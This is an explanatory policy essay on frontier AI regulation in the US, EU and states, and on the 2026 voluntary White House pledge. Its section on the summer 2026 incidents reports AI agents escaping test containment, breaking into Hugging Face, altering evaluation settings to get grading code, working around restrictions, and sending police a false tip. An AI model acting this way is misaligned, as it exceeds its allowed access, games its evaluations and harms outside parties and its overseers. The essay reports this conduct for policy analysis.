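President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president certain powers over private industry. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications) had to tell the Commerce Department about its plans, how it protected the model's parameters, and the results of its red-teaming. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

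A rough calculation gives an idea of the size. A leading Nvidia chip of the time could do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

That would take 10,000 chips more than nine months and cost about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues noted in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) that the reporting rules applied only to systems more advanced than any that existed. Like Altman's licence, the rules placed little burden on current models at the time.

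Some critics still thought the order favoured large companies. Avivah Litan of the research firm Gartner said in TechTarget's *Fears grow about big tech guiding U.S. AI policy* that only large companies could afford the required testing. Her argument is unconvincing at a threshold of 10²⁶, because a start-up that could pay for the training run could also pay for the tests. It would have become stronger as computing got cheaper, if the threshold had stayed the same.

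Biden's order only required companies to disclose information to the government. They did not have to pass the tests they reported, and the Commerce Department could not stop a release. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump took office. Trump rescinded the order on his first day, 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

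### Europe's code of practice

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The proposal classified AI systems by their use, much as IBM later recommended to the Senate. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on. Negotiations over the final text were almost finished when the three largest member states objected.

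In a joint paper in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains that companies could choose whether to sign up, but the rules would bind those that did. Both The Decoder and Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that there would be no penalties at first.

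The governments wanted to protect Europe's own developers, above all Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Both companies had lobbied against strict duties, and Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister. AI experts warned the German government in an open letter that leaving foundation models out of the law would be a historic failure. The paper's proposal had the same weakness as the disinformation code, which Twitter had been able to leave because it was voluntary.

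In December 2023 the negotiators compromised by keeping the idea of a code but backing it with two tiers of legal duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of these duties. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold, and the Commission can add other models.

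The Act does not set out in detail how to do any of this. Independent experts wrote a code of practice to fill the gap, with comments from about a thousand companies, academics and campaigners. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Under the code's safety chapter, a company with a systemic-risk model writes a safety framework and sends it to the Commission's AI Office. It also gives the office a report on each such model and generally has to bring in outside evaluators. The company must report a serious incident within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

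Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among about two dozen companies that had signed the code by early August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and the leading Chinese developers did not sign either. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Meta therefore gains much less by refusing to sign than Twitter gained at the time by leaving the disinformation code.

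The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

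### California's first attempt

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that was much tougher than Biden's order. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

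The bill drew on nearly every proposal of 2023 except licensing. Outside auditors would have checked each developer every year from 2026. The attorney general could have sued for damages, and for a penalty of up to 10% of the model's training cost if a violation caused harm or an imminent danger to the public. The maximum penalty for a model that cost $100 million to train would have been $10 million, or $30 million for a later violation. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train such a model, a requirement similar to part of Microsoft's plan from May 2023.

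OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Some academics feared that developers would stop publishing open-weight models because they could not control how other people used them.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. He also objected that it did not consider whether a model was being used in a risky setting. The point about smaller models has some merit, but it does not explain why he signed SB 53 exactly a year later, since that law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The two bills differed in what they required of developers.

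### SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts to study frontier AI. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that the group's report stressed transparency and that Wiener rewrote a pending bill, SB 53, to follow it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53.

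SB 53's main duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million. The law's text is archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Each company must publish a framework explaining how it identifies catastrophic risks, what safeguards it applies and how it protects its models. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models its own staff use. It can be fined if it breaks its own framework.

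New York's RAISE Act was tougher when it passed in June 2025. It prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required annual safety reviews, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments copied most of California's wording and dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases. They also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports.

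New York added a registration requirement. Under the final text, bill 8828 of the New York State Senate (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of its identity and ownership and paying a share of the costs of the regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. This is not licensing, because the law gives the regulator no power to turn away a company whose model looks dangerous. But the regulator can write further rules on what companies must report.

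Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the same basic duties, a similar registration requirement and the country's first compulsory audits of frontier developers.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers models trained with | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
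| Main duties fall on | Every developer of such a model | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
| Must publish | Safety protocol and audit report | Safety framework and a report on each model | Same as California | Same, plus a yearly audit report |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
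| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, main duties from 2028 |

All three laws in force or on the way shorten the reporting time to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But they define an incident narrowly. If someone steals a frontier model's parameters, or the developer loses control of a model, the developer has to report it only if it results in death or injury. Deception by a model to escape its developer's monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. States would get earlier warning if developers had to report a theft before anyone used the stolen model.

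The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would pay at most $1 million for one violation in California, whereas the European maximum would be $300 million. The laws probably depend more on embarrassment and on the risk that a false statement or an ignored safeguard will come up in a later lawsuit over harm.

The threshold will also need updating, as Altman had told the Senate, because a developer that builds a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations has no obligations under these states' laws. California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to make any changes.

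### What an Illinois auditor will check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read this material on the developer's premises and can forbid copying or note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

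Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, as did the Gujarat factories whose auditors often reported false readings. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the audits check whether companies comply with their own standards, as PwC's assessments of Facebook did. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a company had followed a very lax policy.

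New York may go further. In May 2026, State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill proposing yearly checks by outside verifiers (New York State Senate, 2026). Before 2029, the state would set the minimum access companies must give the verifiers. From 2029, it would also accredit the verifiers and could withdraw accreditation. The bill had not become law by June 2026.

### Washington against the states

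Republicans in Congress have tried repeatedly to override state AI laws, a step lawyers call pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing these laws as part of a large budget bill, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Republican leaders tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, but the final text did not include it.

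Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order that December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states that kept them. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act within days.

Later drafts offered federal rules for AI in exchange for overriding state laws. One, proposed in June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.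 A Senate draft from September would also override state laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). That blocking power would be closer to the licensing proposals of 2023 than anything Congress has passed.

The usual argument for pre-emption is that companies cannot follow fifty different sets of rules. This is fair for AI law in general, since states have also legislated on hiring software, chatbots and much else. The argument is weaker for frontier safety, where the three states use largely the same text and a company that meets the shortest deadline meets the others. All three can also accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule. According to Dougherty (2026), lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the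 American AI market, which few large developers could afford to give up. Pre-emption without a federal standard would return the companies to self-regulation.

### Which tools the legislators chose

| Law | Licensing | Outside audit | Liability for harm | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 (rescinded) | None | None | None | To the government |
| EU AI Act | None, but the Commission can withdraw a model | By the Commission or its experts | Fines; a separate law covers defective products | Mostly to the Commission |
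| SB 1047 (vetoed) | None | Yearly | Damages, through the attorney general | Public and to the state |
| SB 53, California | None | None required | No new right to damages | Public and to the state |
| RAISE Act, New York | Registration only | None required | No private right to sue | Public and to the state |
| Illinois | Registration only | Yearly, from 2028 | Only the attorney general can enforce it | Public and to the state |

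Proposals for new liability rules fared little better than proposals for licences. The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and the American laws mostly left injured people to sue under existing rules.

Disclosure was much easier to put into practice than licensing, because it did not depend on reliable safety tests or a large expert staff. By 2025 most leading developers already published safety policies, so a state could require publication without deciding what a good policy was. In SB 53, California's legislature found that the major developers had made publication "an industry best practice" but that not all of them reported enough.

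Schuett and colleagues had recommended roughly this order. They argued that regulators should begin with broad principles and write specific rules as they learned more, because safety methods were immature and companies understood them best. But they also wanted regulators to watch closely how companies applied the principles and to urgently build their own expertise. The states followed the advice about broad principles more fully than the advice about oversight and expertise.

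Lobbying explains some of what the legislators gave up better than feasibility does. A $10 million fine is no harder to administer than a $1 million one, and Illinois passed compulsory audits less than two years after Newsom vetoed them, although the science of testing was still unsettled. Developers and their investors fought SB 1047 hard, and in 2025 investors and executives from the industry put more than $100 million behind a political group that opposed strict state laws. The group chose Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the State Assembly, as its first target. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, blamed federal inaction on politicians who were "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported.

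Groups outside the industry also helped shape these laws. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, including Encode and the Secure AI Project, which campaign for AI safety. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while other companies would have preferred no state law. Safety campaigners and at least part of the industry could both accept disclosure requirements.

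Fear of losing to China mattered most in Washington. Altman, who had asked for licences in 2023, told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, but states that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Unlike publishing a policy, waiting for a licence could delay a company by months.

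The China argument explains Europe less well, since the French and German governments were mainly worried about falling behind the Americans. China's own rules also weaken the argument. Since August 2023 Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many chatbots to the public, which in practice works much like a licence. Those rules are largely about political content, so they are a poor model for preventing catastrophes, but they did not stop Chinese developers from staying within months of the American leaders.

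### Is this co-regulation?

The EU's arrangement is co-regulation. The Act sets the duties, the code fills in the details, and the Commission can judge whether a company's framework is good enough. The code resembles the European privacy codes that Hirsch described, except that independent experts wrote it and the companies only commented.

California's SB 53 also qualifies, but only through enforcement. The attorney general can sue a company for breaking its framework, but the framework doesn't need official approval, and no official can reject it for being too weak. A company that drops a safeguard has to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. So in February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Anthropic could replace its promise to pause as long as it explained the change. Because companies can be sued for breaking their promises, they have a reason to promise less,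 a problem the FTC had with website privacy policies in 2000.

Schneier complained to TechTarget in 2024 that the AI companies were "actually making the rules". The companies still write most of the rules, but American laws now require them to put those rules in writing, describe them truthfully and follow them until they are revised. In May, Gounardes introduced a second bill (New York State Senate, 2026) that would change this by having the state's AI office set minimum standards for the frameworks by July 2028.

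## The incidents of summer 2026 and the second White House pledge

About six months after California's SB 53 took effect, OpenAI lost control of AI agents it was testing, and in July 2026 the agents broke into another company's systems. By late September, Anthropic had also reported break-ins by its models. President Trump responded with new voluntary commitments, which the heads of six companies signed at the White House.

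### What the companies knew, and who found out

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when some of the agents escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI has also said that on 19 July five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

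In 2023 the best argument for self-regulation was that companies understand their own systems better than any official could. OpenAI had the records of what its agents were doing, but it says it learned of the break-in days later from the victim, Hugging Face.

According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the *New York Times* reported on 29 September that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about the security of its models months before the attack. Company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. If that account is right, OpenAI's main problem was managers' failure to act on what employees had told them, more than a lack of knowledge.

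Anthropic published its own findings on 9 October. During tests and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The tip was treated as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

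Both companies deserve some credit for publishing what they found, since SB 53 probably did not require it. Under that law, a developer that loses control of a model has to report it only if someone dies or is injured. The public record therefore depends on which companies look for incidents and choose to disclose them, so a company that has reported none may still have had some.

### A review framework nobody outside could read

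Trump's order of June 2026 had already given the federal government a voluntary way to examine new models. In August the administration added a framework for government review of new models but did not publish it.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published test for dangerous hacking or weapons knowledge would help developers train their models to pass it and might help criminals. But a government can keep the test questions secret and still publish the procedure. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, protects drug companies' trade secrets but publishes its requirements for evidence. Without the August text, outsiders could not tell which models the government would review or what would happen if it found a serious danger.

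### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a more public proposal in July, calling for a US-led standards body similar to FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that he wanted a "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" way of testing frontier models.

By mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. CNN reported that Hassabis's essay had prompted these talks, which began before that month's public argument over slowing AI development.

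Through a joint body, companies could agree on the same tests, share the cost and hire specialists whom no single company employed. But FINRA has power over brokers because the law makes them join it. An AI body without such a law would be closer to the Network Advertising Initiative, which shrank from twelve members to two when the threat of privacy legislation faded.

Elon Musk suggested that companies test each other's models before release. He named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and also wanted three or four leading Chinese companies to take part. This resembles the nuclear industry's inspections, in which engineers from one utility visit another's plant. Rivals would have the expertise and good reason to look hard for faults, but they would also have a reason to exaggerate what they found. They might also learn trade secrets, which is less of a worry among nuclear utilities.

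Including Chinese companies would address a weakness in every purely American scheme, because the best open-weight models come from China and are only months behind. Rubio-Licht doubted that Chinese labs would cooperate easily.

Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone cannot change what companies do. Testers also need agreed measurements, a way to tell the right people about a failed test, and a rule that companies must fix what testers find. Otherwise, testing could become a "checkbox exercise". The companies' talks could produce the measurements, but a company would still be free to release a model that had failed.

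### Four promises at the White House

On 29 September Trump had lunch with technology executives and then published the *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump signed as well. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits":

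1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls should cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team.** It makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It independently assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
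4. **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

These layers resemble the way large companies check their accounts. Managers keep controls over the books, internal auditors test them, an outside firm audits the accounts, and a committee of directors receives the reports. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress wrote much of this into law in 2002. Chief executives of listed companies must certify the accounts and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. Accountants follow detailed standards, and Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors. The Joint Commitment has a similar structure, but without comparable legal requirements, criminal penalties, detailed standards or public inspection of auditors.

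There is no penalty for breaking the commitments. Trump called them "morally binding" and compared the document to a constitution. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement and that he suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". According to the agreement's text, "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

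### How the two pledges compare

| | July 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Models covered | For testing and reporting, only models more powerful than any already released | Frontier models, in training and in use |
| Dangers named | Weapons, hacking, control of equipment, self-copying, bias | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, unintended access to other systems |
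| Testing | Attacks by staff and outside experts before release | Monitoring, with no particular test |
| Who checks the company | Nobody | An internal team and an outside auditor |
| Who gets the results | The public, in a report on each significant new model | A committee of the company's board |
| Protecting model weights | Yes | Not among the four points |
| Marking AI-generated content | Yes, for pictures and sound | Not among the four points |
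| Penalty | None | None |
| Later regulation | Promises last until rules cover much the same ground | Law is a possibility "over time" |

The 2026 pledge is less precise than the 2023 commitments. Researchers scored the 2023 commitments by dividing them into 30 yes-or-no questions. The 2026 text would yield only a handful, and a company could answer yes to three of them by assigning a team, hiring an auditor and naming directors. Like the chemical industry's Responsible Care codes, the pledge prescribes practices rather than results.

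Neither pledge specifies when a company must hold back a model. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* criticised the 2023 announcement for giving no details on how companies would decide whether to deploy a model or publish its parameters. Over the next three years, the companies wrote safety policies on this question and then loosened some of them, but the second White House pledge still left the decision to each company.

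The main improvement over the 2023 pledge is outside checking. In 2023 companies promised to let outsiders attack their models, but nobody was responsible for checking whether they kept their other promises. The 2026 auditor must examine the company's controls, which could include its monitoring during training. This wider coverage is useful because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, long before any customer could have used them.

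But the auditor checks whether the controls are working "as intended", and the company decides what it intends, so a company with weak controls could pass if they work as designed. PwC certified Facebook's privacy programme on much the same basis while Facebook was dealing with the Cambridge Analytica affair. The four points also don't require anyone to publish the auditor's report or send it to the government, whereas Illinois will require both for its compulsory audits.

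The accord also sets no qualifications for auditors and does not say who should pay them. TRUSTe's privacy seals showed how little a paid certifier may check. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly to protect those who do the work properly from careless competitors who undercut them.

The FTC could still treat a broken promise as deception, and the promise about hacking is more specific than most of those from 2023. A company's lawyers would probably reply that it had promised only to have controls for preventing break-ins, not to prevent every one.

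The board committee may matter more than it seems, because many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors who make no good-faith effort to oversee a central risk. In 2019 the state's highest court allowed such a suit against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose board had no system for monitoring food safety before a listeria outbreak killed three people. These cases are hard to win, but a director who has received a written warning from an auditor can't easily claim ignorance. At OpenAI, such a committee might also have heard the warnings that managers reportedly ignored.

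### Who welcomed it and who did not

Trump defended the voluntary approach partly by arguing that AI models are too complex for outsiders to examine. Duball quotes him saying it would be "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". Eric Schmidt had made a similar argument in 2023. Trump's argument is hard to reconcile with the document he had just signed, whose third point depends on outsiders being able to examine the models.

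Zuckerberg made a better case, calling the commitments "a start." A voluntary scheme can begin at once, and auditors will learn which checks are useful before lawmakers have to choose any. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety research.

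The accord also brought in xAI, one of the companies that most needed a commitment. It had received an overall F from the Future of Life Institute that summer and had not joined the White House commitments of 2023. The accord changed less for Anthropic and OpenAI. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already doing, or had already promised, some of what it required. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed in 2023, did not sign this time.

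The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave the accord a qualified welcome. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called it in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulatory standard for frontier AI, but warned that it left other questions about governing the technology unanswered.

Shortly before the accord, former Federal Communications Commission chairman Tom Wheeler argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* against relying on such schemes. He was concerned with how to make AI laboratories' decisions serve the public interest. The accord does little about this, because its auditors report to directors, who mainly answer to the company and its investors, and a safeguard that protects people outside the company may be a poor investment for shareholders.

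Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the voluntary approach. He argued that only legal liability, regulation and changes to the "race dynamics" among developers could reduce the harm, because the public was suffering the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was also sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing, and expected incidents like the recent hacks to become more serious as models improved.

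Pascal's "only" is too strong. The companies' own decisions to pause training and cut internet access did reduce some risks that summer, before any court or regulator had ordered them to act. But he was right about the incentives, which the accord does not change. A company that spends heavily on controls still competes with one that does the minimum, and both can say they have complied.

Others accepted the accord as a first layer but wanted it backed by law. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argued that it would need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed. Earlier that September, the Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* had warned that treating voluntary rules as permanent could lead to a decade of promises without enforceable accountability. The White House had called its 2023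 commitments a bridge to government action. Three years later, the next administration responded to a much more serious set of events with another voluntary pledge and a weaker suggestion that law might follow.

### Why Congress did not require safety reviews

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would make one part of the accord compulsory by requiring frontier laboratories to let outside evaluators work inside their development teams. Politico reported on 15 September that OpenAI supported the bill. Amodei had also called for evaluators to have access like that of employees. Opposition from the leading companies therefore does not fully explain the lack of a law, at least on this point.

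Requiring companies to accept evaluators would have been a much milder step than licensing. If a rule only guarantees access, an evaluator inside a company can discover that a model is dangerous, but the company still decides whether to release it. OpenAI could support such a rule while Altman still believed that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. The September Senate draft went further because it included a power to block unsafe models.

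The main obstacles were Trump's opposition and disagreement in Congress. On the day the companies signed the accord, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails". He told an audience in Washington that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had made an earlier House task force's recommendations obsolete, and called agreement on new ones "elusive".

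Johnson's point is partly fair, since detailed rules written for the chatbots of 2024 would not have covered most of the problems of agents. But a duty to admit evaluators can apply to any kind of model. The FRONTIER Act would have let the people inside each company decide what to look for.

Competition with China was part of Trump's reasoning too. He described AI as a race with no "second place". The two countries had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington the week before. But Trump said he had not wanted to do much with China because the United States was ahead.

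Voters seemed more willing to slow down. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also reports that people who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest personal donations in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million. These donations make it harder to present the accord as a bargain between a regulator and an industry with opposing interests. But they do not prove that money decided the policy, and Trump had opposed strict AI rules since returning to office.

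Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, according to Federal News Network. That may help supporters of mandatory reviews, but any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. Trump can also veto a new bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### Investigators use the laws they already have

When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball noticed that he left out the FTC, which had begun investigating that summer. In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from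 Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

The FTC was using the power over unfair and deceptive practices that it had used against Facebook and TRUSTe. It can compel companies to produce emails and answer questions, which neither METR nor an auditor under the accord can do. Its power to punish is less certain. A company that promised careful testing and ignored its own staff might have deceived customers, but Hugging Face's harm did not come from relying on OpenAI's promises as a customer. The FTC could argue instead that the testing was unfair, but that claim depends on substantial injury to consumers. Anthropic has said that the investigation could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models.

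Under the AI Act, the European Commission has broader powers over the models themselves. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, according to The Next Web, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contained and tested their models.

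The Commission may first have to show that the AI Act applies. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". OpenAI could answer that it never meant to test its agents on the outside world. If that argument succeeds, the Act would, oddly for a safety law, cover a planned experiment on the internet but exempt an accidental one.

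Both inquiries focus on companies that disclosed their incidents, which could discourage others from doing the same. For decades, American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential programme run by NASA have usually been able to avoid a penalty, though not for accidents or crimes. The accord includes no similar protection, but AI regulators could offer it for early reports while still punishing concealment.

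### May rivals agree to slow down?

Competition law limits how far companies can jointly regulate themselves. On 18 September, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that now includes xAI. They alleged that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Eleven days later, Huang stood beside several of the same leaders at the White House and said developers were "moving together as one".

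The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If the four companies agreed to delay their best models, customers would have fewer products to choose from, and in that respect the agreement would resemble a cartel's limit on output. Private plaintiffs who prove that such an agreement harmed them can recover three times their losses.

Competitors who agree to limit competition for safety reasons may still break antitrust law. In the 1970s a society of American engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding that competitors could not justify the rule by claiming that competition itself was bad for public safety. An agreement between AI companies to slow down because the race is dangerous seems open to the same objection.

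The subscribers still have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Similar speeches are weak evidence of one, since executives can reach the same opinion separately. Companies are also allowed to lobby together for a law that would restrain them all. A company that pauses on its own, as OpenAI did, has made no agreement with its rivals. Shared safety tests are easier to defend than a shared timetable, because courts usually weigh the benefits of a common standard against its effect on competition.

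Companies can therefore exchange information about dangers fairly freely, but have much less freedom to agree with one another not to go ahead. This limit applies to Schmidt's 2023 idea of an agreement among the leaders not to race to the bottom. It would also apply to any rule of Hassabis's standards body that barred members from releasing a model, unless the government backed it.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about the idea. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department and the FTC set a precedent in cybersecurity in 2014, when they said that companies could generally share information about threats without breaking antitrust law. Such guidance reassures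 companies about the government's intentions, but it does not stop customers from suing.

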